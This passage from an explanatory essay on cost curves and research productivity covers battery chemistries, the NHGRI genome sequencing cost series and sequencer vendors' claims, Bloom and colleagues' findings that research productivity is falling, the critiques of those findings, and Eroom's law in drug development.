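LFP cells store less energy per litre, so Ziegler and Trancik's adjustment reduces their price advantage. If an LFP pack held a third less energy per litre than an NMC pack (a round figure), its 37% price advantage would shrink to 5%. On that measure the move to LFP was hardly progress, yet buyers of cars and grid storage have bought LFP in very large numbers. Energy density evidently matters less to them than the formula assumes, at least once a car can go far enough on one charge.

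Sodium-ion cells replace lithium with sodium, which is abundant and cheap, but they have tended to be heavier for the same energy. The Chinese maker CATL now has one that stores 175 watt-hours per kilogram, about the same as LFP, and it powers the first mass-produced passenger car with a sodium-ion battery. Joule Post's *Sodium-Ion Batteries Hit 175 Wh/kg and 10,000 Cycles* (2026) reports that sodium-ion output in 2025 was still under 1% of lithium-ion output, and that the International Energy Agency thinks sodium-ion cells cannot undercut LFP at current lithium prices.

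The 2026 survey, which priced sodium-ion cells for the first time, supports the agency. They cost $80 per kilowatt-hour in China, against $58 for an average LFP cell. Huang (2026) is more optimistic in *Sodium batteries to cut below LFP costs in 2027*. At a learning rate of 20%, sodium-ion cells would need about one and a half doublings of cumulative production to fall from $80 to $58, which is not much for a product made in such small quantities. But LFP will probably get cheaper too, especially with lithium at 80,000 yuan.

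Sodium-ion cells could matter even if they stay more expensive. Each kilowatt-hour of lithium-ion cells takes 0.6 kilograms of lithium carbonate, so a rise of roughly 260,000 yuan a tonne in its price would close the $22 gap. The price rose by about twice that in 2021 and 2022. Once factories can make sodium-ion cells in volume, buyers will be able to switch to them in the next lithium shortage, which should limit how far battery prices can rise.

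### Several chemistries on one curve

A single curve from 1991 to 2026 therefore covers products made with different materials. Ziegler and Trancik found a hint of this in their data. The price of cylindrical cells followed cumulative production more closely than the price of all shapes did, while the price of all shapes followed time more closely. They suggest that learning by doing and economies of scale are clearest within one design, and that switching between designs keeps cells as a group improving over time.

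The slope also depends on where the curve begins. Koh and Magee estimated that the cost of storing energy fell by only 3.1% a year across a range of technologies, probably because most of their data were for lead-acid batteries. If all rechargeable batteries are counted as one technology, the curve shows decades of slow progress and then a sharp acceleration, but a curve that starts in 1991 leaves out the slow decades.

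The combined curve measures the price of storing a kilowatt-hour with whichever design is selling. That is the right measure of whether energy storage is still getting cheaper, but it is weaker evidence for Wright's law, since LFP is cheap largely because iron is cheap, and making millions of cobalt cells did not change the price of iron. Extending the curve also assumes that another design will be ready when the current one stops getting cheaper. BloombergNEF's candidates include solid electrolytes and anodes made of silicon or lithium metal.

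Ziegler and colleagues think that batteries improved so quickly partly because electrodes and electrolytes can be combined in many ways, and that this leaves room for further improvement. They also warn that the market can settle on one design too early, because a new chemistry has to compete with an old one that already has large factories and cheap suppliers. Sodium-ion cells now face this kind of competition from lithium-ion cells.

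## Genome sequencing

Around 2008, biologists replaced their whole method of reading DNA, rather than changing one part at a time as battery makers did to lower the cost of storage. Within four years, the cost of reading a human genome (the roughly three billion letters of a person's DNA) had fallen about 900-fold. People who doubt that progress is slowing often plot this cost beside a line for Moore's law. But the cost also fell slowly or not at all for long stretches, and the number of new drugs per research dollar fell for decades, including the years when genomes were getting cheaper fastest.

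### What the series counts

The figures come from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which has collected cost data since 2001 from the large sequencing centres it funds. They include labour, management, chemicals, utilities, overheads, the price of each machine spread over three years, initial data processing and submission of the data to a public database. They exclude quality control, the development of new methods and all later analysis, such as finding where a person's DNA differs from other people's and working out what the differences mean.

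NHGRI publishes two series. The cost per megabase (a million letters) is what the centres spent divided by what they read. The cost per genome is a calculation from it:

cost per genome = cost per megabase × 3,000 × coverage

Coverage is the average number of times a machine reads each letter of the genome. It has to be well above 1 because machines read fragments from random places and would otherwise miss some letters, and because repeated readings expose errors. Short fragments are harder to place and need more coverage. NHGRI assumes 6-fold coverage up to 2007, 10-fold for one quarter and 30-fold since April 2008.

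Cost per megabase and cost per genome fell by very different amounts when the sequencing method changed. Between October 2007 and April 2008, the cost per megabase fell from $397 to $15, a factor of 26, while the cost per genome fell from $7.1 million to $1.35 million, a factor of five. The cost per genome fell less because the new machines had to read more letters to sequence each genome.

The cost per genome is also mostly hypothetical. Wetterstrand and LoTempio explain in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* that human DNA became the majority of the centres' output only in 2009, and that the centres often sequenced other species before then. The dog genome, which is about as large as the human genome, cost some $30 million over a project that ended in 2005. The series gives $13.8 million for October of that year because it records the cost in a single quarter, not over a whole project.

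Some accounts start instead from the Human Genome Project's total cost of $2.7 billion (in 1991 dollars). That makes the fall in cost look almost 30 times larger, but the total includes mapping, early technology development and the genomes of several other organisms. The project's working draft of the human sequence cost about $300 million.

The series seems to be over. Its last figure is for May 2022, and NHGRI last updated the page in May 2023, although it still promises regular updates there. The final figures are also based on little sequencing. In the three months to November 2019, the centres read enough DNA for about 18,000 genomes, but in each of the last two quarters they read enough for only about 23. Those two quarters have the same output and cost, so the May 2022 figure may repeat the one before. Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that anyone will produce a successor, since sequencing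 is now spread over many research groups and several kinds of machine whose data are not interchangeable.

### From one fragment at a time to millions

Until 2007 the centres used a method that Frederick Sanger invented in the 1970s. A laboratory copies a DNA fragment many times in a mixture containing a few altered letters, each of which stops the copying wherever it lands. This leaves copies of every length, each ending in a dye whose colour identifies its last letter. A machine pulls the copies through a thin tube, shortest first, and reads the colours in order. Each tube gives 500 to 600 letters, and a typical large machine ran 96 tubes at once.

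The machines that replaced the older sequencers fix millions of DNA fragments to a glass surface and copy each one into a cluster. They wash dyed DNA bases over the surface, photograph it, and identify the next base in every cluster from its colour. Then they remove the dye and repeat the cycle, about 35 times on the early machines and up to 150 times on later ones. Each wash reaches every cluster, so adding more clusters adds little to the cost of a run.

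The drawback of cheap sequencing is that it produces short fragments. A computer can place a piece of 100 letters fairly easily if it has a finished human genome to compare it with, but assembling a genome from such pieces alone is much harder. Wetterstrand and LoTempio therefore say that the $1,000 genome "is really the $1000 alignment", since it depends on the expensive first genome.

### The curve from 2001 to 2022

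The table uses the quarterly figures in Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand's *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*, a chapter by two members of NHGRI's staff:

| Period | Cost per genome at start | Cost per genome at end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.1 million | −35% a year |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,743 | −82% a year |
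| October 2011 to April 2015 | $7,743 | $4,211 | −16% a year |
| April to October 2015 | $4,211 | $1,245 | −70% in six months |
| October 2015 to November 2018 | $1,245 | $1,392 | +4% a year |
| November 2018 to May 2022 | $1,392 | $525 | −24% a year |

Sequencing costs were already falling faster than Moore's law in the first period, because centres grew and made better use of the same basic method. The steeper fall that followed is a little sharper in the NHGRI series than it was in the laboratories. New machines arrived in about 2006 and 2007, and NHGRI collected figures on them before the centres put them into production, but the series counted only Sanger sequencing until October 2007.

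By 2012 the fall in sequencing costs had nearly stopped. Between April and October of that year, the cost rose from $5,901 to $6,618. Grant's *Price Drop for Sequencing Slows*, in the magazine The Scientist, reported this as the first increase on record, but the series had risen once before, by 0.1% in mid-2005.

By then Illumina, an American company, dominated the centres' production, and at the start of 2013 NHGRI stopped collecting figures on the two rival machines. The lack of competition might explain the plateau. The fall in 2015 gives that idea some support, because it came from Illumina's HiSeq X Ten, which used largely the same chemistry in many machines running in parallel. A company with serious rivals might have offered something like it sooner. But the series can't confirm this, because NHGRI merged its cost categories into a single figure in 2009. That figure doesn't separate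 Illumina's prices from wages and overheads, which don't fall just because chemistry improves.

Experience did not lower the cost much either. Between October 2015 and November 2018 the centres' cumulative output grew 3.6-fold, but the cost per genome rose slightly. It then fell to $606 by May 2019, probably because of Illumina's newer NovaSeq machines, and ranged from $454 to $942 over the next three years.

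### Moore's law and the choice of start date

NHGRI's graphs of the cost of sequencing a human genome include a line for Moore's law, which starts at the first recorded cost in 2001 and halves every two years. By May 2022 that line had reached $78,229, about 150 times the actual cost of $525.

Nearly all of the gap opened in four years. The line was 1.7 times the actual cost in October 2007 and 384 times in October 2011. It was widest in October 2015, at almost 600 times, and has narrowed since. So for the last six and a half years of the series sequencing was losing ground to Moore's law, though on the graph it still sits far below the line. (The line is also an idealised Moore's law, which chips themselves have not kept up with.)

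These are the average yearly falls up to May 2022 from different starting points:

| Starting point | Fall per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | 44% | 1.2 years |
| October 2007 | 48% | 1.1 years |
| October 2011 | 22% | 2.7 years |
| January 2015 | 24% | 2.5 years |
| October 2015 | 12% | 5.3 years |
| Moore's law line | 29% | 2 years |

Sequencing costs fell much faster than Moore's law would predict if measured from 2001 or 2007, but more slowly if measured from 2011 or later. Starting in October 2015 instead of January 2015 halves the measured rate of decline, because it leaves out the arrival of the HiSeq X Ten.

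In *Not the great stagnation*, written during the steep years, the blogger Razib Khan marvelled at a fall of "two orders of magnitude in four years" and was glad that progress continued in some domains. He described those four years fairly, but the fall was weak evidence against stagnation in general, since the same series was close to stagnant three years later.

The fall in sequencing costs changed what biologists could attempt. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand describe the HapMap project, which set out in 2002 to catalogue common human genetic differences. Sequencing the whole genomes of the roughly 250 people it sampled might have cost over $2.5 billion, so the researchers sequenced chosen parts and tested the rest for known variants. At $100 per genome, the chemicals for 250 genomes now cost about $25,000.

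### What the makers claim now

Competition returned around the end of May 2022, when Ultima Genomics emerged from secrecy with nearly $600 million of funding and a claim to have reached the $100 genome, as GEN reported. NHGRI's series put the cost at $525 that month. Most of the difference probably comes from accounting, since makers usually quote only the price of chemicals and other supplies at full output.

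Complete Genomics (2023), an American subsidiary of the Chinese company MGI, then announced a machine with a price below $100 per genome for laboratories that could read up to 50,000 a year. These are the claims for 30-fold coverage in 2026:

| Company | Price per genome | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ultima Genomics | $60 | announced in October, down from $80 |
| Complete Genomics | $100 | $1 per billion letters |
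| Element | $100 | promised for its Vitari machine |
| Roche | $150 | both strands of the DNA |
| Illumina | perhaps about $150 | for a flow cell due in 2027 |

The $60 figure comes from Ultima Genomics (2026), the $100 from Complete Genomics (2026), and the others from Omics! Omics!'s *Roche Axelios1 Run Pricing* (2026), a post on a specialist blog. Biotech Today, in a note reposted on Simplify, points out that Ultima's details don't specify which costs the $60 includes. Taken at face value, Ultima's claimed price has fallen by about 11% a year since 2022. At the pace of Moore's law, its 2022 claim of $100 would have fallen to about $22.

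Illumina is mostly improving its existing products. Its *NovaSeq X Series innovation roadmap* schedules an increase in the output of its largest flow cell (the glass plate that holds the fragments) from 25 billion to 35 billion fragments in the first half of 2027. If the price of the plate stayed the same, the cost per fragment would fall by 29%. The blog Omics! Omics! suggests this may be "old wine in new bottle", since many laboratories already get close to 35 billion from the current plate. The roadmap quotes a customer whose usable output has risen by roughly 30% since buying the machine.

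A laboratory also has to buy the machine, so its cost per genome depends on how much it uses the machine. The next table spreads each list price over three years, as NHGRI does. The Ultima prices and capacities come from Ultima Genomics's February announcement (2026).

| Machine | List price | Genomes a year at capacity | Machine cost per genome at capacity | Machine cost per genome at 2,000 a year |
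|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete Genomics T7+ | $800,000 | 28,000 | $10 | $133 |
| Ultima UG200 | $850,000 | 30,000 | $9 | $142 |
| Ultima UG200 Ultra | $1,250,000 | 60,000 | $7 | $208 |

At 2,000 genomes a year, the machine costs more than the chemicals, and the most expensive machine uses the cheapest supplies. Labs also pay for staff, sample preparation, repairs, failed runs, storage and interpretation. Human Longevity (2026), a company that sells to the public, charges $599 for a genome of clinical quality, ten times Ultima's figure. Medical work can also need far more data than research. Comparing a tumour with healthy tissue can take more than 90-fold coverage, which would triple the cost of the chemicals alone.

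Roche's price of $150 per genome is based on a $2,400 run that yields 16 genomes, and it assumes that the laboratory uses each sensor chip 20 times. According to Omics! Omics!, Roche had not said what a chip costs or who pays if one fails early.

Genomes from different makers also differ in accuracy and coverage. Illumina (2025) reported that Ultima measured its accuracy on a subset that leaves out 4.2% of the genome, and that on the full benchmark Illumina's machine made one-sixth as many single-letter errors. Illumina was testing a rival, and Ultima has since replaced the model tested, but the omission matters for any price comparison. Illumina (2026) launched TruPath Genome, which covers regions that ordinary short fragments handle badly and costs $395 according to BiopharmaWatch. If customers switched to it, the average price per genome would rise, but they would also get better coverage.

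### Forecasting across a change of method

In 2004, NHGRI began funding research into new sequencing methods under what became its *$1,000 Genome Program*. Extending the Sanger trend from October 2007 would have put the $1,000 genome in 2028, while extending the new trend from October 2011 would have put it around the start of 2013. The series first fell below $1,000 in February 2019.

The first forecaster would have predicted a cost of $1.3 million for October 2011, four years ahead, which was 168 times the actual figure. Farmer and Lafond's method, which treats cost as a random walk with a trend, would have put the typical error of that forecast at less than a factor of two. The yearly ups and downs in the cost of Sanger sequencing reflected how unevenly that method improved and gave no indication of when another would replace it. The second forecaster, extending the steep trend, would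 have done just as badly in the other direction, predicting about $20 per genome for April 2015, when the actual cost was more than 200 times that.

The old trend therefore predicted the cost of Sanger sequencing reasonably well but was useless for predicting the cost of a genome. Adding the collapse in cost to the data doesn't fix the forecast, because the resulting average rate didn't hold in any of the periods. Knowing about the new machines, which were already on sale, might have helped in 2007.

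Roche's sequencing machine, launched on 29 June for research use only, now poses the same problem (Roche 2026). It converts DNA into a molecule fifty times longer that carries the same sequence, then reads that molecule electrically as it passes through one of millions of tiny pores in a reusable chip. MedTech Dive quotes an analyst who called the machine the "greatest credible competitive threat in years" to Illumina. Its launch price is no lower than its rivals', but Omics! Omics! reports a calculation by Nava Whiteford that reading one strand instead of both would cost about $30 per genome, with more errors. Independent tests would have to show whether such a genome is good enough to count as the same product.

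## Progress per researcher

NHGRI's figures for the cost of a genome leave out the cost of inventing new sequencing methods. Most cost curves likewise show how fast a technology improved but not how many people it took to improve it. In late 2016 the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb began circulating an attempt to measure that effort, which the *American Economic Review* published in 2020. They found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, which is now the best-known figure in the debate.

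### Growth divided by effort

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × effective researchers

Research productivity is therefore the growth rate divided by effort, so it halves if the same growth comes to need twice as many researchers.

Head counts of researchers are often missing, so the team usually divides research spending by the average income of American men with a degree. If a laboratory spends $10 million when a graduate earns $10,000, its budget could hire 1,000 graduates. If it spends $100 million decades later, when a graduate earns $80,000, it could hire 1,250. Spending has risen tenfold, but the number of effective researchers has risen by only a quarter. The method also partly adjusts for talent, because weaker recruits earn less and so add less to the budget.

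An "idea" here means anything that raises a technology by a fixed percentage. Bloom and his co-authors call this a convenient definition and say their title might more accurately have been about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" tests the assumption in Romer's growth model that a fixed number of researchers can sustain a fixed rate of growth forever. In the 1990s, Charles Jones pointed out that national totals contradicted this assumption, since the number of researchers had multiplied and growth had not sped up. Defenders of the model replied that a growing economy keeps adding products. If products multiply as fast as researchers, the number of researchers per product stays the same, and they may be as productive as ever. Checking this required following individual products for decades.

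### Chips

Chip density doubled about every two years, which the team treats as constant growth of 35% a year, compounded continuously (41% from one year to the next). To measure effort, they gathered the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers around the world, including once-important firms such as Fairchild. The number of effective researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. With growth taken as constant, this means research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years.

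Many of these firms also do research that has nothing to do with chips, so the team tried other ways of adding up the spending:

| What counts as chip research | Fall in research productivity, 1971–2014 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold |
| Each firm's spending, weighted by the share of its patents that are for semiconductors | 8-fold |
| All spending by chip firms, with less weight on conglomerates | 26-fold |
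| Intel alone, weighted by its patents | 347-fold |

The Intel figure is poor evidence about the industry. Intel accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so the figure mostly reflects Intel's own growth.

The growth rate is also uncertain. The 18-fold estimate assumes 35% a year throughout, but the number of transistors per chip grew by about 49% a year up to 2005 and 29% a year afterwards. With that slowdown, the fall would be roughly 28-fold. The journal version also measured progress by the semiconductor industry's productivity growth, which gives falls of between 5-fold and 13-fold, according to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bui's (2025) slides about the article. Research productivity fell on all of these measures, but the size of the fall is much less certain than the well-known 18-fold figure suggests.

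### Crops, diseases and firms

An ear of corn is much the same product as it was fifty years ago, which makes farming a good test. American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Bloom and colleagues compared the growth in yields with public and private research on each crop from 1969 to 2009. They counted research on better seeds alone, and then repeated the calculation with research on crop protection, such as pesticides, included:

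| Crop | Rise in effort, seeds only | Fall in research productivity | Rise in effort, with crop protection | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 23-fold | 52-fold | 5.3-fold | 12-fold |
| Soybeans | 23-fold | 19-fold | 7.3-fold | 5.8-fold |
| Cotton | 11-fold | 3.8-fold | 1.7-fold | none (it rose 1.7-fold) |
| Wheat | 6.1-fold | 12-fold | 2.0-fold | 3.8-fold |

The broader count seems fairer, since modern seeds do some of what sprays used to do. It also gives much smaller falls, and none for cotton.

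In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, on What's New Under the Sun, economist Matt Clancy notes that a corn plant in Iowa yields about as much grain as it did in 1963. Yields per acre more than doubled because farmers now grow more than twice as many plants on each acre. Some crop research has other aims, such as helping crops survive drought or need less pesticide, and yields in an ordinary year don't reflect those benefits. An OECD essay adds that growth in broader measures of American farm productivity has slowed too, and that neither climate nor pests easily explain the slowdown.

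For medicine the team measured progress by the years of life that falling death rates save:

years saved = share of deaths from the disease × years lost by a typical victim × percentage fall in its death rate

If a disease causes 20% of deaths, costs its victims ten years each and becomes 1% less deadly, the gain is 0.02 years per person, or 20 years per 1,000 people. As a measure of effort they counted papers about the disease in PubMed, a database of medical research, or only the papers that reported clinical trials:

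| Disease | Period | Fall in years saved per paper | Fall in years saved per clinical trial paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 1975–2006 | 1.2-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 8.2-fold | 22.6-fold |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 5.3-fold | 25.3-fold |

The disease case studies are the weakest. They measure effort by counting papers, but authors can split the same work into more papers. They also compare papers from all over the world with American lives saved, and deaths from heart disease fell partly because people smoked less. Research productivity for cancer rose until the mid-1980s and then began to fall, so a field may get easier before it gets harder.

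To check whether these cases were typical, the team measured progress at companies listed on American stock exchanges by growth in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker. Among the 469 firms they could follow for three decades, effective researchers rose 3.8-fold and sales growth per researcher fell 9.2-fold. Research productivity rose at only about 12% of the firms. But a firm's sales growth usually slows as the firm gets bigger, whatever its researchers achieve, so comparing the same firms over decades includes this slowdown in the measured decline. The journal version adds census data on American manufacturing firms, for which Bui reports that research productivity fell only about 2-fold, whether the team measured research in dollars or by counting scientists.

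Clancy also gathers evidence from other countries and fields. Boeing and Hünermund repeated the company analysis and found a similar decline in Germany and a steeper one in China. Miyagawa and Ishikawa found a mixture of rises and falls across Japanese manufacturing industries, with no statistically significant decline overall. In a master's thesis on machine learning, Besiroglu (2020) found that the number of researchers in computer vision had grown about tenfold while progress on standard tests had not sped up. This result is hard to interpret because test accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

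### The whole economy

Even if research on every existing product gets harder, people might keep inventing new products that are easy to improve. Bloom and colleagues therefore also examined the United States as a whole. They measure progress by the growth of total factor productivity in each decade, and effort by national investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but also includes software, books, music and films.

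Between the 1930s and the 2000s, the number of effective researchers increased 23-fold, while research productivity fell 41-fold. Research productivity fell slightly more than 5% a year, halving about every 13 years. Most of this fall came from rising research effort. Only a small part came from slower productivity growth, which fell by a factor of about 1.8 (23 × 1.8 is about 41). Between the 1980s and the 2000s, research productivity fell 1.7-fold, entirely because effort rose.

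The team explains this combination with a model that Charles Jones had proposed in 1995:

growth rate of *A* = α × *A*^(−β) × *S*

Here *A* is the level of technology, *S* is the number of effective researchers, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly research gets harder as technology improves. If β is zero, this is Romer's model, and a fixed number of researchers produces steady growth. If β is above zero, each advance makes the next percentage point of growth harder to achieve, and growth stays steady only if *S* grows at β times the growth rate of *A*.

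For the American economy, research productivity fell by about 5% a year while technology grew by about 1.5%, so β is about 3.4. Each time technology doubles, the next 1% of growth takes about ten times as much research. For chips, research productivity fell by about 7% a year while density grew by about 35%, so β is about 0.2, and each doubling of density means the next 1% takes only about 15% more research. Chip research still became much less productive because density doubled so many times. By this measure, chips are the easiest technology in the study to keep improving, which may be why companies were willing to spend so much on them.

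Growth can therefore stay steady while research productivity falls, as long as research effort keeps rising. In the model, with β at 3.4 and growth starting at 1.5% a year, a constant number of researchers would see growth halve in about 20 years and halve again about 40 years after that, though technology would keep improving. Bloom and colleagues suggest that slower growth in research effort may already have contributed to the worldwide productivity slowdown of the early 21st century.

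### The burden of knowledge

The model does not explain why research gets harder. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, offered one explanation in *The Burden of Knowledge and the Death of the Renaissance Man* (2009). He argued that each generation has to learn more before it can add anything new. Scientists can respond by training for longer, or by specialising more narrowly and working in teams. He found that the age at which inventors received their first patent had risen and that research teams had grown.

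Longer training explains only a little of the decline by itself. Someone who starts original work at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses five of forty productive years, or an eighth. Teams matter more, because if a problem that one person could once solve now takes five specialists, output per researcher falls by 80% even if each specialist is as able as that person was. The growing number of authors per scientific paper fits this account, though authors also add one another's names for reasons unrelated to specialisation.

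In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) point out that Jones linked older inventors and larger teams to economic growth only in a theoretical model. It is still unclear how much of the 41-fold fall comes from the burden of knowledge.

### Drugs and Eroom's law

Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. By 2010 it was around one-eightieth of its 1950 level. They called this trend Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelled backwards.

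They suggested four causes. A new drug has to be better than the old ones, which are often excellent and, once their patents expire, cheap. Regulators have become more cautious after each safety scandal. Companies have tended to add staff and money to be first. And the industry overestimated how well laboratory tests on a single molecular target would predict what a drug does in a patient.

Bloom and colleagues measured effort in effective researchers, starting in 1970. By 2007, the number of new drugs per effective researcher had fallen 11-fold, halving about every 11 years, which is close to Scannell's rate. It then partly recovered, and by 2014 it was down 5-fold from 1970.

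The 2020 paper *Breaking Eroom's Law*, which Scannell co-wrote, dated the start of the recovery to about 2010 and credited better information about which targets matter in a disease and a shift towards rare diseases. The Congressional Budget Office calculated that American regulators approved 60% more new drugs in 2010–19 than in the decade before.

The improvement has since stalled. Approvals peaked at 59 in 2018, when members of the American industry's trade association spent about $80 billion on research. From 2022 to 2024 there were 37, 55 and 50 approvals, while members spent about $100 billion a year. Approvals per billion dollars fell from about 0.7 to about 0.5, before adjusting for inflation, though the rate is still better than in 2010. Approval counts also give a drug for a few thousand patients the same weight as one for millions. About half of recent approvals are for rare diseases,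 where trials can be small and cheap, so part of the recovery came from a change in the kinds of drugs being developed.

Cheap genome sequencing did not prevent the long decline in new drugs per research dollar, partly because sequencing was never the main expense. Clinical trials take up about half of companies' research spending, and roughly nine in ten drugs that enter them fail. If early laboratory work made up a third of the cost of a new drug and then became free, the industry would get 1.5 times as many drugs per dollar. At Scannell's rate of decline, that one-time gain would be gone in just over five years.

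Reducing failures in clinical trials is a bigger opportunity. Minikel and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that drugs whose target has support from human genetics are 2.6 times as likely to get from clinical trials to approval. This genetic evidence depends on reading the DNA of very large numbers of people. Sequencing whole genomes became cheap only after 2008, and a drug usually takes more than ten years to develop, so cheap sequencing came too late to have started the recovery around 2010, but it could still help future drugs.

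### Percentages or absolute gains

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues criticized Bloom's paper in 2021 in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, arguing that its result depends on the definition of an idea. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors to a chip instead of a fixed percentage, research productivity in chips has risen 64,000-fold. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* similarly questioned why the percentage version should be the benchmark.

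Measuring gains in percentages seems right for chips, since a better design can shrink every transistor on the chip. The choice is less clear in the other cases, because Guzey and colleagues show that crop yields and American total factor productivity have both grown in roughly straight lines. But research productivity still falls there when gains are measured in absolute terms. If the yearly gain stays constant, research productivity falls by the same factor that effort rises, which is about 23 for both corn seeds and the whole economy. Using percentages, the fall is 52-fold for corn seeds and 41-fold for the economy.

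Guzey's team more fairly complains that Bloom and colleagues measure gains in crop yields in percentages but gains in life expectancy in years, although both have risen in straight lines. If researchers choose whichever unit makes progress look steady, the measured fall in research productivity depends only on growth in the number of researchers. In medicine, though, using years slightly weakened the case for Bloom's thesis, because percentage gains would have shrunk faster as life expectancy rose.

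Clancy replies that the standard growth models already assume absolute gains. For example, an economy with a technology index of 100 that spends $20 billion on research and gains 2 points grows by 2%. When the index reaches 200, people are twice as rich, and the same share of their income pays for $40 billion of research. If a dollar still buys as much progress, the index gains 4 points, again 2%. Wages have doubled too, so $40 billion hires the same number of researchers as before. A constant number of points per dollar is therefore the same as a constant percentage per effective researcher. Bloom's result for the whole economy then means that a research dollar buys fewer points than it used to, so research productivity has fallen whether gains are measured in points or percentages.

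In a short response to Guzey's team, Bloom and his co-authors said that ideas have no natural unit, and that if rising effort produces only linear growth, exponential growth is certainly getting harder to achieve.

### Counting the researchers

Guzey and colleagues also tried to adjust away the 18-fold rise in chip researchers. They start from Bloom's narrower count, which rises 8-fold. They suppose that only half of today's semiconductor research concerns chip density, because the same materials now go into solar cells and sensors. That reduces the rise to 4-fold. They also suppose that the best people left for software, so the typical chip researcher has slipped from the top 0.25% of ability to the top 0.75% and has a quarter as many ideas. That eliminates the rise. Finally, they suppose that the companies have become old and bureaucratic, which halves what their researchers achieve. Under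 these assumptions, ideas look twice as easy to find as in 1971.

They do not believe this conclusion and offer it only to show how fragile the 18-fold figure is. Leaving out research unrelated to semiconductors is sound, and some allowance for solar cells and sensors is probably right. The adjustment for talent relies on studies of mathematically gifted young people and on the claim that wages don't reflect ability closely. The adjustment for bureaucracy doesn't correct the count. If old companies make it harder to turn research into better chips, research productivity has still fallen, but because of the companies rather than a shortage of ideas.

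Talent is the most serious of these issues, because a profession that grows 18-fold probably can't maintain its average ability. Fort and colleagues cite work by Ekerdt and Wu, who find that research productivity falls temporarily as more workers move from production into research. Bloom's team also adjusted for researchers duplicating one another's work. In their appendix, doubling the number of researchers produces only about 1.7 times as many ideas, so an 18-fold rise counts as about 9-fold.

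Guzey's team also objects to total factor productivity as a measure of innovation, because it fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982 while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and American life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. They are right that it is a poor guide over a single decade, but the error would have to be enormous, and keep growing, to hide constant research productivity. With 23 times as much research effort as in the 1930s, true growth would have to be 23 times as fast as it was then. Clancy applies the same test to chips. For research productivity to have stayed constant, the share of chip research aimed at density would have had to fall from 100% in 1970 to about 5%.

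### From research to patents, and from patents to growth

Bloom's ratio compares research directly with growth and skips the ideas in between. Fort and colleagues split it in two:

growth ÷ research = (patents ÷ research) × (growth ÷ patents)

One study matched confidential Census Bureau records on American private-sector firms to the patents those firms applied for between 1977 and 2016. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose by about half. Among stock-listed companies, the group that many earlier studies used, the ratio fell slightly. Adjusting for researchers' wages instead of consumer prices would have made the rise larger, because wages grew faster than prices.

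They also measured how a firm's patenting changes when it spends more on research. In the late 1970s, a 10% increase in research spending was associated with about 2.5% more patents, and by the 2010s with about 4.6% more. The link may not be causal, because something else, such as a promising new technology, may have led firms to increase both.

The connection between patents and growth held up as well. In 1977–82, a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster had sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster. In 2012–17 the difference was 3.7 points. What declined was the growth that patenting firms had in common, whatever their own patents did. Adding up their five-year figures gives this breakdown of patenting firms' total sales growth:

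| Percentage points | 1982–2002 | 2002–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Total growth in sales | 65 | 10 |
| Linked to firms' own patents | 11 | 7 |
| Linked to changes in employment | 19 | −1 |
| Everything else | 37 | 4 |

(The columns don't add up exactly because of rounding, and the 37 points are partly due to census data on finance firms' sales beginning only in 1992.) Fort and colleagues suspect that ideas now spread less between firms, perhaps because large companies have become better at keeping rivals out.

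Fort and coauthors' results partly agree with Bloom's, although their title suggests otherwise. Growth linked to patents was between 1 and 4 percentage points in every five-year period, with no upward trend, while research spending nearly tripled, so the growth linked to patents per dollar of research fell by something like two-thirds. They acknowledge this puzzle and explain that more research brings a firm more patents but does not guarantee faster percentage growth in its stock of patents, which their growth estimates use. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether "idea" means a patent, as Fort uses it, or a percentage improvement, as Bloom does.

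Patents are also a doubtful measure of ideas. Patent law changed a lot during these four decades, and firms file for strategic reasons, so more patents per dollar do not necessarily mean more inventions per dollar. Fort and colleagues concede that unpatented ideas may matter more for growth and may be getting harder to find. Their best defence of the measure is that the link between patents and sales held steady, whereas it would have weakened if patents had become trivial. But a patent can also help a firm take customers from a rival, which raises its own sales without adding to the economy.

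In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) used census data on American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, rather than patents, to estimate how much a firm's productivity rises with its research. They found that the returns had risen sharply. They attribute slow growth to new technology going out of date faster because rivals overtake it.

A lot of research can go into replacing knowledge that has gone out of date. If a firm has a stock of useful knowledge worth $100 million and 15% of it goes out of date each year, the firm has to spend $15 million a year on research to maintain it. If 30% goes out of date, it has to spend $30 million. Its researchers may be finding ideas as easily as ever, but research productivity as Bloom defines it would halve, because the same growth takes twice the spending.
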